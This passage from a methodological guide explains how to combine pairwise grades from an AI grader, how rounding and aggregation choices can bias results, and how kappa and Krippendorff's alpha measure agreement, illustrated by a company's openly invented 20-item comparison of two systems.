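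| Grades of one pair | Mean, k = 1.5 | Mean, k = 3 | Median | "Same" if directions conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Much better, somewhat worse | +0.25 | +1 | Between the two | Same |
| Much better, somewhat worse, somewhat worse | −0.17 | +0.33 | Somewhat worse | Same |
| Much better, same, same | +0.5 | +1 | Same | Same |
| Much better, somewhat better, somewhat better | +1.17 | +1.67 | Somewhat better | Somewhat better |

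In the second row, the strength ratio determines which system wins the item. Rounding can also favour one system. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, rounded average human ratings to the nearest level, with halves going up. On one set of essays, 46.8% of the averages were exactly half-way between levels. On a signed scale, rounding halves up would turn +0.5 into "somewhat better" but −0.5 into "same", which favours A. Rounding halves towards zero treats both systems alike.

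Recording "same" whenever grades conflict works well for two grades but badly for many. If each grade independently has an 80% chance of having the right winner, two grades conflict 32% of the time and five conflict 67% of the time, while the majority of five is right 94% of the time. So with more than two grades, the median is better, provided each order appears equally often. If the two middle grades differ, the company can use the one nearer to "same", or "same" itself if they favour different systems.

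For HelpSteer2-Preference, Wang and colleagues used the rounded mean of the three most similar grades, which depends on the spacing between the grades' numerical codes. Suppose four annotators give −1, 1, 2 and 3. The closest three are 1, 2 and 3, with a mean of 2, or "better". If "much better" were coded as 5 instead of 3, the closest three would be −1, 1 and 2, and their mean of 0.67 would round to 1, or "slightly better". The spacing affects both which grades are kept and what their average is. Wang and colleagues also removed the 10% of pairs whose three closest grades spanned more than two points, and the codes affect which pairs meet that criterion.

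The company combines its two passes by recording "same" when they pick opposite winners and otherwise taking the grade nearer to "same". The combined tally is 1 much better, 6 somewhat better, 7 same, 2 somewhat worse and 4 much worse. A's net wins fall from 3 to 1, and the break-even ratio falls from 1.75 to 1.33. Only one item had opposite winners, but four others moved between "same" and a "somewhat" grade.

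### Measuring agreement

The two passes gave the same grade on 14 of the 20 items, or 70%. Some of that agreement would happen by chance, especially if both passes used one label very often. *Cohen's kappa* corrects for this. It is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect. *Quadratic-weighted kappa* also gives partial credit for near misses. The definition in *On The Direct Maximization of Quadratic Weighted Kappa* (2015) is

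κ = 1 − (Σ wᵢⱼ Oᵢⱼ) ÷ (Σ wᵢⱼ Eᵢⱼ), with wᵢⱼ = (i − j)² ÷ (ℓ − 1)²

where *i* and *j* are the category numbers, ℓ is the number of categories, *O* is the observed count for each combination, and *E* is the count expected by chance. As *Discrimination, Calibration, and Ranking* (2026) explains, the top of the fraction is the squared error between category numbers, so the coefficient assumes equal spacing.

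It also adds no extra penalty for crossing zero. A disagreement between −1 and +1 has the same squared difference, 4, as one between +1 and +3, but only the first reverses the winner. HelpSteer2-Preference has no "same" grade, so numbering its six grades by position makes −1 and +1 neighbours. The reversal then has a penalty of 1, while the disagreement between +1 and +3 still has a penalty of 4.

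For the company's two passes, the average squared difference is 0.45 and the value expected by chance is 3.24, so κ = 1 − 0.45/3.24 = 0.86. Combining the passes cut A's net wins by two-thirds, yet κ is high, mostly because both passes put the five strong losses far from the other items. Without those five items, κ is 0.59.

An agreement coefficient can also be low when the ratings mostly match, if nearly all the grades are alike. In *From Judgments to Issues* (2026), a study of legal summaries, two sets of ratings matched exactly 78.6% of the time and never differed by more than a point, but kappa was −0.11. A company whose items are mostly graded "same" may get a similarly poor coefficient from a consistent grader, so it should print the full table of paired grades along with the coefficient.

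*Krippendorff's alpha* also compares observed disagreement with the disagreement expected by chance. *Counting on Consensus* (2026) lists among its advantages that it works with any number of graders and when some grades are missing. *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior* (2026) gives the formula for its ordinal form, in which the distance between two categories is the number of grades in the categories between them plus half the grades in each of the two.

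The company's 40 grades include 9 much worse, 5 somewhat worse, 8 same, 16 somewhat better and 2 much better. The distance from "same" to "somewhat better" is 4 + 8 = 12, and from "somewhat worse" to "same" it is 2.5 + 4 = 6.5. After squaring, the first disagreement counts 3.4 times as much as the second, only because "somewhat better" was a common grade. The ordinal form avoids equal spacing, but like the signed-rank test it gets its spacing from how often the grader used each label. It also doesn't single out reversals, since the distance between "somewhat better" and "somewhat worse" is 18.5, less than the 21 between "same" and "much better".

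Alpha for the two passes is 0.83, just above the usual threshold of 0.80 for firm conclusions. Alpha and quadratic-weighted kappa are often close. In *SHOE* (2026), kappa was 0.590 and ordinal alpha 0.566 on the same ratings. Neither can replace a count of the items on which the winner changed.

### What a rise from 0.489 to 0.878 means

The quadratic-weighted kappa for the raw HelpSteer2-Preference grades was 0.489. It rose to 0.843 when Wang and colleagues kept the three closest grades for each pair and removed pairs with a wide spread. Removing the undecided pairs raised it to 0.878. They conclude that removing outlying grades effectively improves agreement.

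But choosing the closest grades would raise agreement even if the annotators were guessing. Five annotators tossing coins, as in the earlier example, would always have three matching grades, so keeping only those three would raise kappa from about 0 to 1. Removing undecided pairs also raises kappa, but by less, because the remaining grades are further apart and more disagreement is expected by chance.

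The 0.878 therefore measures agreement on the data kept after selection, which matters to someone training a model on them. The 0.489 better indicates how well two annotators would agree on a new pair. Wang and colleagues report both. A company that discards difficult items should also report both, and calculate its main agreement figure before discarding anything.

*Beyond Correlation* (Elangovan, Xu and colleagues, 2024) shows how much agreement depends on the mix of clear and unclear items. Five people labelled whether one sentence followed from another. Alpha was 0.70 among the people and 0.72 between their majority label and a Claude model's label, so the model seemed to do as well as a person. But on the items where all five people agreed, the model's alpha was only 0.83, compared with 1.00 for the people. On the least clear items, the people's alpha was 0.04 and the model's was 0.37.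 The paper recommends reporting agreement separately for clear and unclear items.

High agreement among model graders doesn't show that they are accurate. On a set of assistant replies, the four graders that Rao and Callison-Burch compared had an average quadratic-weighted kappa of 0.66 with one another but only 0.31 with the human labels. A second model would therefore be a weak check on the company's grader. The company would learn more by having staff grade some of the pairs without seeing the model's grades.

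### The company's report

Gondara and colleagues recommend publishing the exact grading format and settings, how often scores tie, how the evaluator balanced the order of the answers, and the share of replies the software could read. Ayyagari also recommends at least five repeat runs and results from more than one grader. The company hasn't done all of this and should say so in its report. The results of the copied-pair and length checks below are invented, like the grades.

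**Result for A relative to B, 20 items**

| | First pass | Both orders combined |
|---|---|---|
| Much better | 1 | 1 |
| Somewhat better | 9 | 6 |
| Same | 3 | 7 |
| Somewhat worse | 2 | 2 |
| Much worse | 5 | 4 |
| Net wins | +3 | +1 |
| Net strong wins | −4 | −3 |
| Break-even strength ratio | 1.75 | 1.33 |
| Sign test, all decided items | 10 to 7, p = 0.63 | 7 to 6, p = 1.00 |
| Sign test, strong grades only | 1 to 5, p = 0.22 | 1 to 4, p = 0.38 |

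**How the company produced it**

| | |
|---|---|
| Grading | One model compared the answers side by side, using the company's four-criterion rubric. The appendix gives its version, settings and full instructions. |
| Coding | None. With strength ratio k, A's total is 7 − 4k in the first pass and 4 − 3k in the combined grades. |
| Tie rule | The grader could answer "same". In the combined grades, opposite directions count as "same", and otherwise the grade nearer to "same" stands. |
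| Order | A came first on ten items in the first pass, and the second pass reversed every pair. The first answer won 17 of the 32 gradings that named a winner. |
| Agreement between passes | 14 of 20 grades matched and one item changed winner. Quadratic-weighted kappa was 0.86 and ordinal alpha 0.83. |
| Copied answers | The grader returned "same" on all 20 pairs. |
| Length | The longer answer won four of the six strong grades in the first pass. |
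| Not done | The company ran no repeats in the same order, used no second grader, and had no staff grade the items independently. |
| Conclusion | A won slightly more items and B won more of the large differences. Twenty items are too few to establish either lead. |

**Examples of the strong losses**

- *Moving customer records to a new system.* A told the customer to delete the old records before checking the copy. B put the check first. Both passes graded A "much worse".
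- *Moving invoices between accounts.* A left out the step that keeps each invoice linked to its payment, so staff would have had to rebuild the links by hand. Both passes graded A "much worse".
- *Scheduling a migration.* A's plan would have closed the online shop for a working day, while B's ran overnight. The first pass graded A "much worse" and the second "somewhat worse", so the combined tally counts it as "somewhat worse".
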